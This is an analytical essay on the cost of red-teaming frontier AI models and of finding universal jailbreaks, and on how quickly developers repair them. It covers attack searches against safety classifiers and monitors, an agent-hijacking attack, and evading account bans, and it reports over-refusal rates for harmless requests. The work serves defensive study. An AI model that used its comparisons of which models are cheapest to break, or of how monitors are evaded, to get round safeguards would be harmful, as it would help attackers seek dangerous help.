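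OpenAI probably ran much of the search on newer chips, since it reports A100-equivalent hours. An H100 can do roughly three times as much arithmetic per hour as an A100, so the same work might take about 233,000 H100-hours. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* prices an H100 at $2.82 an hour, and Sarı's November median is $3.92. At these prices, the search would cost $0.7 million to $0.9 million, so about $1 million is a reasonable estimate.

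The $1.36 million is a lot compared with what companies pay human testers. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes and drew almost 2,000 participants. But it is very little for a leading AI developer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $25 billion in spring 2026, and at that rate the company takes in $1.36 million in about half an hour.

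OpenAI also paid to train GPT-Red, which may well have cost far more than the search. Wallace and colleagues give no figure for the training in GPU-hours or dollars.

### What continuous testing adds

OpenAI doesn't say how much calendar time the 700,000 hours of searching took. If the search took a month, continuing at that pace after release would cost about $16 million a year. Searching at a tenth of that pace would cost $1.6 million a year, slightly more than the original search.

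A testing campaign before release has an end date, but continuous testing needs permanent staff to reproduce each attack, repair the safeguards and check that older repairs still hold. Ten people at $300,000 per person would cost $3 million a year, more than twice the estimated cost of OpenAI's search.

Safeguards can cost more than the search or the staff because they run on ordinary conversations as well as attacks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, which would be $237 million for a company spending $1 billion a year on running its models. Anthropic's later classifiers need far less computing power, which probably saves more money than making its own red-teaming more efficient could.

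### The price of a working attack

Three organisations have published figures on what it takes to find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic tested early classifiers with human volunteers, first in a private bounty and then in a public demonstration. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search against two companies' classifiers. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models with a single automated toolkit and reported the results in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

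| Who searched | Target | Reported cost | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 people in Anthropic's bounty | Prototype classifiers | More than 3,000 hours, with up to $15,000 on offer | No |
| 339 people in Anthropic's demonstration | Classifiers for chemical weapons | About 3,700 hours and $55,000 in prizes | Yes |
| UK AISI | Anthropic's classifiers | $330 and 660,000 queries | Yes |
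| UK AISI | GPT-5's input classifier | $210 and 800,000 queries | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000, by estimate | No |

Prize money understates what human testing costs. In the demonstration, four participants got answers to all eight questions and shared the $55,000, though Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks clearly universal. The prizes come to about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours worked, and nearly all participants were paid nothing. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost $370,000. Bounties save developers money as long as enough skilled people are willing to work for only a chance at a prize.

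UK AISI's totals of $330 and $210 also cover only the final searches, which leaves out most of the work. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. Three months of one researcher's time at $200,000 a year would add $50,000, about 150 times the cost of the search against Anthropic's classifiers. But an attacker pays this only once, and later searches cost a few hundred dollars each.

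Similarly, FAR.AI's prices cover using its toolkit but not building it. Some of the parts came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and on some models an expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 for the two strongest models is FAR.AI's estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend using this toolkit, and a different method might cost less. Even so, the four models faced the same attacks, and the most secure cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5.

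The expert time needed to jailbreak some models has also risen, from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher. At $100 an hour, that is a rise from $17 to $700. Davies attributes such gains to investment in safeguards and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

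Automation makes each attempt cheap enough that attackers can afford hundreds of thousands of queries, as UK AISI's searches used. Automated attackers sometimes need far fewer attempts than people, as Anvil did when it extracted Claude's hidden reasoning.

### Where each side saves money

Suppose a developer and an outsider both use Luna to attack Astra. Each conversation costs about 29 cents, so at a success rate of 0.5%, both pay about $57 per success. The outsider can stop after one success, but the developer wants to find every weakness and pays $5.7 million for a run that produces 100,000 successes, many of them near-copies of each other.

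Retraining hurts the outsider more than the developer. If it cut the success rate to 0.005%, the outsider's expected cost for one success would rise from $57 to $5,700, while the developer could repeat the run for the same $5.7 million. The second run would produce only 1,000 successes, however, so each new training example would also cost the developer 100 times as much.

Developers also get more information from each attempt than outsiders do. UK AISI had an inside view of OpenAI's safeguards and often developed universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Outsiders would probably need longer, because they usually see only an answer or a refusal.

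An outsider also has to find out whether the model's answer works. Participants in Anthropic's demonstration had an automatic grader, but someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. This can require far more resources than the search for a jailbreak, and a jailbreak that produces convincing but wrong instructions may be useless. In hacking, by contrast, an attacker can often test code within seconds.

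Account bans add another cost for outsiders. UK AISI ran its searches on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Suppose half of its 660,000 queries had triggered a warning and the company had banned each account after 100 warnings. The search would have used up 3,300 accounts. At $20 each, they would have cost $66,000, or 200 times the reported $330. Large-scale attackers may pay less per account, but opening thousands of them is conspicuous.

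Outsiders can avoid some of these costs by practising on open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers, where no provider can ban them. Davies found these models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Practice on a weak model doesn't always help, though. In the late-2025 contest, the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL all failed on Claude Opus 4.5.

Copying an attack is cheaper still. If one person spends $14,000 to find a jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it for free until the developer fixes it. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by giving public techniques the highest score for discoverability.

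Developers could benefit from other people's discoveries in the same way, but only if they hear about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If nobody reports an attack, the developer has to pay to rediscover it.

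Outsiders can also choose which model to attack. A developer may spend millions making its own model expensive to break, but an attacker who needs only moderately capable help can use Grok 4.5 for $24. The safeguards still matter when the attacker needs something that only the best models can do. For less demanding tasks, the attacker's cost depends on the cheapest adequate model, and no single developer controls that cost.

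### What the next dollar buys

More attempts usually bring more successes, but each additional attempt tends to add less. The table shows this in The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which start at a 4.7% success rate for a single attempt.

| Attempts | Gain in success rate | Gain per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 28.9 points | 3.2 points |
| From 10 to 100 | 29.4 points | 0.33 points |

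Each tenfold increase in attempts added about 29 percentage points, so the gain per attempt fell by a factor of ten. If C is the number of attempts and b is the gain from each tenfold increase, the success rate follows roughly

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where a is the rate for a single attempt. The gain from one more attempt is then about b ÷ (2.3 × C). A developer who has already spent $1 million would get about a tenth as much from the next dollar as one who has spent $100,000. The formula must stop working at some point, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

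A better attacker can do more with the same budget. In OpenAI's data-leak test, GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder scenarios that GPT-Red solved, so spending more on GPT-5.5's tokens would have helped very little. A developer whose search has stalled should consider training a better attacker or adding a different one before paying for more attempts from the same model.

Returns don't always fall steadily. In Google DeepMind's tests, attacking agents found new failures in Gemini 4 Argon about 40% faster after the first 150 attempts than before, perhaps because they learned from earlier attempts. A developer that stopped at 150 because it expected diminishing returns would have missed most of the weaknesses.

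Counting attempts can also hide how much work each one takes, since one might be a single sentence and another an hour of work by an agent. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that attack methods can differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they use, and it proposes measuring robustness by the total computation an attacker uses. This would make attacks easier to compare, but it would leave out human skill, banned accounts and the work of checking answers.

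### What developers would have to publish

Developers and outsiders both pay for computing and skilled labour, but the published figures cover different parts of those costs. The most useful comparison would be how much a developer has to spend to raise an outsider's cost by one dollar. To calculate that, developers would have to publish:

- The cost of finding each new, distinct attack of a given severity, before and after every round of repairs, with the same attacker and the same budget.
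- Full curves of success against computing cost, including how much the search finds when the attacker can't see classifier verdicts.
- The cost of breaking the model from accounts that face normal bans, including the price of replacing them.
- The yearly cost of defence, divided into searching, training attackers, staff and running the safeguards, together with the number of harmless requests those safeguards block.
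- The number of people who use each known jailbreak before its repair, since copying lowers the cost per attacker.

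## Whether repairs arrive faster than new attacks

A developer can leave some attacks undiscovered and still keep a model fairly safe, as long as each attack stops working soon after an outsider finds it. How soon depends on how often outsiders find new ones. If they find λ working attacks a day and each stays usable for T days on average, then

average number of open attacks = λ × T

An attack is open from the moment an outsider gets it to work until a repair takes effect, so T covers both noticing the attack and fixing it.

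Suppose outsiders find one working universal jailbreak every two days, so λ is 0.5, and each stays open for one day. On average, 0.5 jailbreaks are open. If the discoveries come at random moments, the chance that at least one is open at any given time is

1 − e^(−λT) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

where e is about 2.718. The simpler formula from the case for rapid repair would give 33%, because it assumes that outsiders start on the next jailbreak only after the last one closes. To get below 5%, λT can't exceed about 0.051. At this rate of discovery, the developer would have to close each jailbreak within about two and a half hours.

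Training that halves the rate at which outsiders find jailbreaks (λ) helps exactly as much as halving the time each one stays open (T), because the two are multiplied. A developer that needs a full day for each repair could still have an open jailbreak less than 5% of the time if outsiders found one only once every 20 days.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula uses the average time an attack stays open, and a few slow repairs can greatly increase that average. If a developer closes nine out of ten jailbreaks in 2.4 hours but needs 30 days for the tenth, the average is 3.1 days. With one discovery every two days, at least one jailbreak would be open 79% of the time.

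Discoveries may also come in bursts, for example when somebody posts a technique online and others adapt it. If four variants appear together about every eight days, and each stays open for a day, the average number of open attacks is still 0.5. But the open periods overlap, so at least one attack is open only 12% of the time.

The model also assumes that the developer can work on any number of repairs at once. If a single team makes repairs one at a time, taking a day for each, at least one jailbreak is open 50% of the time instead of 39%. At 0.9 discoveries a day the share rises to 90%, and above one a day the backlog grows without limit. Automated attackers make a growing backlog more likely because they can produce many findings in one night.

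The most important assumption is that each repair closes exactly one attack. If attacks instead come in families of four that exploit the same weakness, and repairing the first closes the rest, new jailbreaks appear only every eight days and the developer has nearly ten hours for each repair instead of two and a half. If instead half of all repairs open a new gap that outsiders then find, each original discovery leads to two repairs on average, including repairs to gaps that later repairs open. This doubles the original rate of new jailbreaks, and with one-day repairs at least one jailbreak is open 63% of the time.

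OpenAI reran old cyber jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and then tried systematic variations of them. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The repairs, or Astra's new training, had apparently blocked more than the exact attacks that testers had reported.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an even larger improvement against one kind of attack, the extraction of a model's hidden reasoning. Adaptive automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. But the GPT-6.2 models also became less resistant to jailbreaks, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's system card.

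### Whether an attacker is running out of ideas

If a model has a limited number of weaknesses and the developer keeps repairing them, the rate of discovery should eventually fall. A falling success rate doesn't prove that the weaknesses are running out, because the attacker may be repeating attacks that no longer work. The share of successful attacks that belong to a previously unseen family is more informative.

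Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking codes in the Second World War. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is roughly

number of families seen exactly once ÷ number of attacks seen

To see why, suppose one attack in the collection had arrived last. It would have looked new only if no other attack in the collection belonged to its family. Repeating this for every attack gives the share that would have looked new, which is the share whose families appear only once.

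If a developer has collected 20,000 successful attacks, and 120 families appear only once among them, the estimate is 120 ÷ 20,000, or 0.6%. That is low, but the next 500 successes would still have about a 95% chance of including a new family. An attacker with 83 successes a day would find a new family about every two days, the same rate as in the opening example.

The developer has to count attacks before removing near-duplicates. If it kept only one attack from each family, every family would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. The estimate also depends on how broadly the developer defines a family, so the trend under a fixed definition is more informative than any single figure. The count should restart after each repair, because repairs change which attacks work.

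The 0.6% applies only to the attacker that produced the collection. An attacker that has narrowed to one style, as Tava's small models did, will rarely find a new family of attacks even if the target has many other weaknesses. Likewise, a low estimate for Anthropic's Anvil alone would not have reflected the 18 strategies that only human testers used.

With two attackers, a developer can also estimate what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. In Anthropic's comparison, the human samples contained 48 strategies and Anvil's contained 36, with 30 in both, so the estimated total is

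48 × 36 ÷ 30 ≈ 58

Together, the samples contained 54 strategies, which leaves about four that neither side used. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the two searches are independent, whereas people and machines both tend to find the easiest strategies first.

### UK AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6

OpenAI and UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds before the model's release in July 2026. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and often needed only hours to develop them. Some got the model to complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker would have had nearly all of its hacking ability.

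By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and repair each jailbreak that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. The rate of discovery showed no clear sign of falling. If UK AISI was right, the repairs were probably blocking individual attacks more often than whole families of them.

UK AISI's testers had much better access than an outsider would. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and saw the classifiers' verdicts during testing. Without that access, the work that took UK AISI hours would probably take days or weeks.

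But many outsiders can search at once, so the rate of discovery depends on their combined effort:

λ = skilled hours that outsiders spend per day ÷ hours needed per jailbreak

If a jailbreak takes an outsider 40 hours to find, and outsiders together spend 20 hours a day searching, they will find one every two days. If better safeguards raise the 40 hours to 400, outsiders will find one every 20 days, and the time allowed for each repair will rise from two and a half hours to about 25. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is worth tracking how much expert time each jailbreak takes from one model to the next.

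### How long experts need to break each model

The best-known figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes an increase from minutes to several hours. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, had earlier given the times as ten minutes and seven hours, a factor of 42. All three accounts probably describe the same comparison, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence of progress.

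According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in long agentic conversations. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, an Indian Express article carrying New York Times reporting, also says it took about six hours to break OpenAI's newest chatbot, very likely referring to the same test.

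| Date | Model | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Two models released six months apart | About ten minutes of expert work to break one, seven hours for the other |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No qualifying jailbreak by four private firms, but new ones from OpenAI's own search |
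| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | A regression in jailbreak resistance, after which OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse |

The time experts needed rose steeply in 2025 and then stayed at a matter of hours through July 2026. Safeguards may still have been improving, because the tests covered different kinds of request and the testers gained experience and better tools over the same period. If better attackers still need six hours, the safeguards have improved too. Hours of human work also become a less useful measure as programs take over more of the search.

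Astra's result is the most encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A jailbreak of Astra counted only if it produced help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked whether the model could still do the task well. The private firms testing GPT-5.6 initially had to show only that an attack produced forbidden output on several examples. The testers' access may also have differed. OpenAI mentions telling Astra's private testers which safeguards had blocked an attempt, while GPT-5.6's testers could also read the monitor's reasoning.

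OpenAI's own testers, who could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got it to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. One part of this automated search used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, but that estimate covers only the target model's computing. We therefore can't use it to tell whether Astra was harder to break than GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI's search used more than 700,000 GPU-hours.

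### Documented repair times

Developers often report fixing a weakness that an attack exploited but seldom say how long the fix took. The clearest cases come from work with outside testers.

| Problem | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Within one business day of the report |
| More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards, May to August 2025 | No individual times, but the teams met about once a week |
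| Private firms' findings on GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | All before launch, so at most about five weeks |
| Missing refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | One week from the report to an updated version |

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, found in ChatGPT Agent. The flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's security measures made the flaws harmless, but then got past those measures by also hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time.

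This repair was very fast, but the attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws. An engineer can correct faulty code and check that the attack no longer works, whereas a jailbreak usually has no single faulty line to correct. One business day is therefore probably close to the best case.

UK AISI's work on the biology safeguards is a better guide to jailbreaks. UK AISI sent OpenAI a dozen reports over roughly three months, or about one a week. OpenAI responded with three kinds of repair: changes to the product, corrections to how the system enforced its policies, and extra training for classifiers. If each repair also took a week, an average of one weakness would have been open at any time.

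UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, so a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing. In the model, this kind of detection slows the discovery of new attacks even if repairs get no faster.

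Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repairs of very different sizes but gives no repair times. When government testers found that certain false annotations could get harmful text past a classifier, Anthropic patched the weakness. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack. A redesign presumably takes longer than a patch, but it can still be the better choice. If attacks come in families of four and a redesign blocks the whole family, it could take up to four times as long as a patch without leaving more attacks open on average.

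All of these times start when a tester reports the problem. Criminals won't report their attacks, so the developer's monitors have to detect them. On deliberately difficult test sets, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The misses may not be random, because a jailbreak designed to fool the monitor could evade it every time and remain usable for months, however quickly the response team works.

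A repair also has to work. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but UK AISI could not check the final repair because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. A developer can therefore declare an attack fixed before anyone outside the company has confirmed it.

### Classifier updates and model retraining

A developer can change a setting or ban an account within hours. Retraining a classifier takes longer, mainly because engineers have to test the new version. Anthropic's shortened test for its reasoning-extraction classifiers takes three hours, which alone exceeds the two-and-a-half-hour limit in the opening example.

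Retraining the main model is even slower. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, GPT-5.6 on July 9, GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, at intervals of 8 to 11 weeks. Developers can update a model between releases, but a weakness they can fix only in the next release will stay in the model for about five weeks on average, and longer if testers find it too late to change that release's training.

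Retraining can help much more than a patch. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking help with severe biological harm, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. Attacker models had written these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse here than it would in ordinary use. Still, updating a classifier cannot give the model itself this kind of resistance.

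The fastest documented change to a model's own refusals came shortly before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. In tests described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening of DNA orders. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30 and received an updated version on November 6 that refused 100%.

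OpenAI may not have retrained the model that week. The versions that SecureBio tested shared the same checkpoint (the saved state of the underlying model) and differed in their safeguard configurations, so OpenAI may have changed the model's instructions or other settings. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all the requests throughout, so the gap was in one layer and an attacker would still have had to get past the classifiers.

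Putting these times into the model shows how much depends on the kind of repair:

| Average time an attack stays open | Share of time with at least one open, if outsiders find one every two days | How rare discoveries must be to stay below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 5% | One every 2 days |
| 1 day | 39% | One every 20 days |
| 1 week | 97% | One every 4.5 months |
| 8 weeks | Almost 100% | One every 3 years |

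Retraining the main model is too slow on this schedule to serve as an emergency response. It makes discoveries of new attacks rarer, while classifiers and account bans shorten the time each attack keeps working. In biology tests of GPT-5.5, experts who kept trying got the model itself to fail, but OpenAI's monitoring classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. When another safeguard already blocks an attack, the developer can wait for the next round of training to repair the model.

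Developers of open-weight models don't have this choice. They can release a safer version, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For those copies T has no limit, and the number of working attacks can only grow.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Developers could answer much of the question by recording four dates for each severe jailbreak: when somebody first used it, when the developer noticed it, when a safeguard first blocked it, and when an outside tester confirmed that variations failed too. To find the date of first use, a developer could search stored conversations for earlier cases with its repaired classifier. This would show how long attacks work before anyone reports them, a period that current repair times leave out.

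If outsiders found a new attack every two days, two months of records would contain about 30 discoveries, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. If they found one every 20 days, the same precision would take 20 months of records. Developers release new models much more often than that, so they would have to combine records from several models or companies.

These records would miss attacks that the developer never learned about. To estimate those, testers would have to repeat the same search after each round of repairs, with the same number of hours and the same tools. One team would have the same inside access as UK AISI, and another would use ordinary accounts that the developer could ban. Comparing how long the two teams took would show how to convert UK AISI's hours into an outsider's. Sorting the successful attacks into families would show whether the repairs were blocking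 more than one attack at a time, and comparing the teams' findings would give an estimate of what both had missed.

Each result should also come with the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. In biology tests that OpenAI reports, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

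If the next jailbreak took longer to find each round, while repair times and over-refusal stayed about the same, repairs would be overtaking attacks. If outsiders with ordinary accounts could still find a new universal jailbreak within hours of each repair, a developer that took a day to close each one would have at least one open most of the time.
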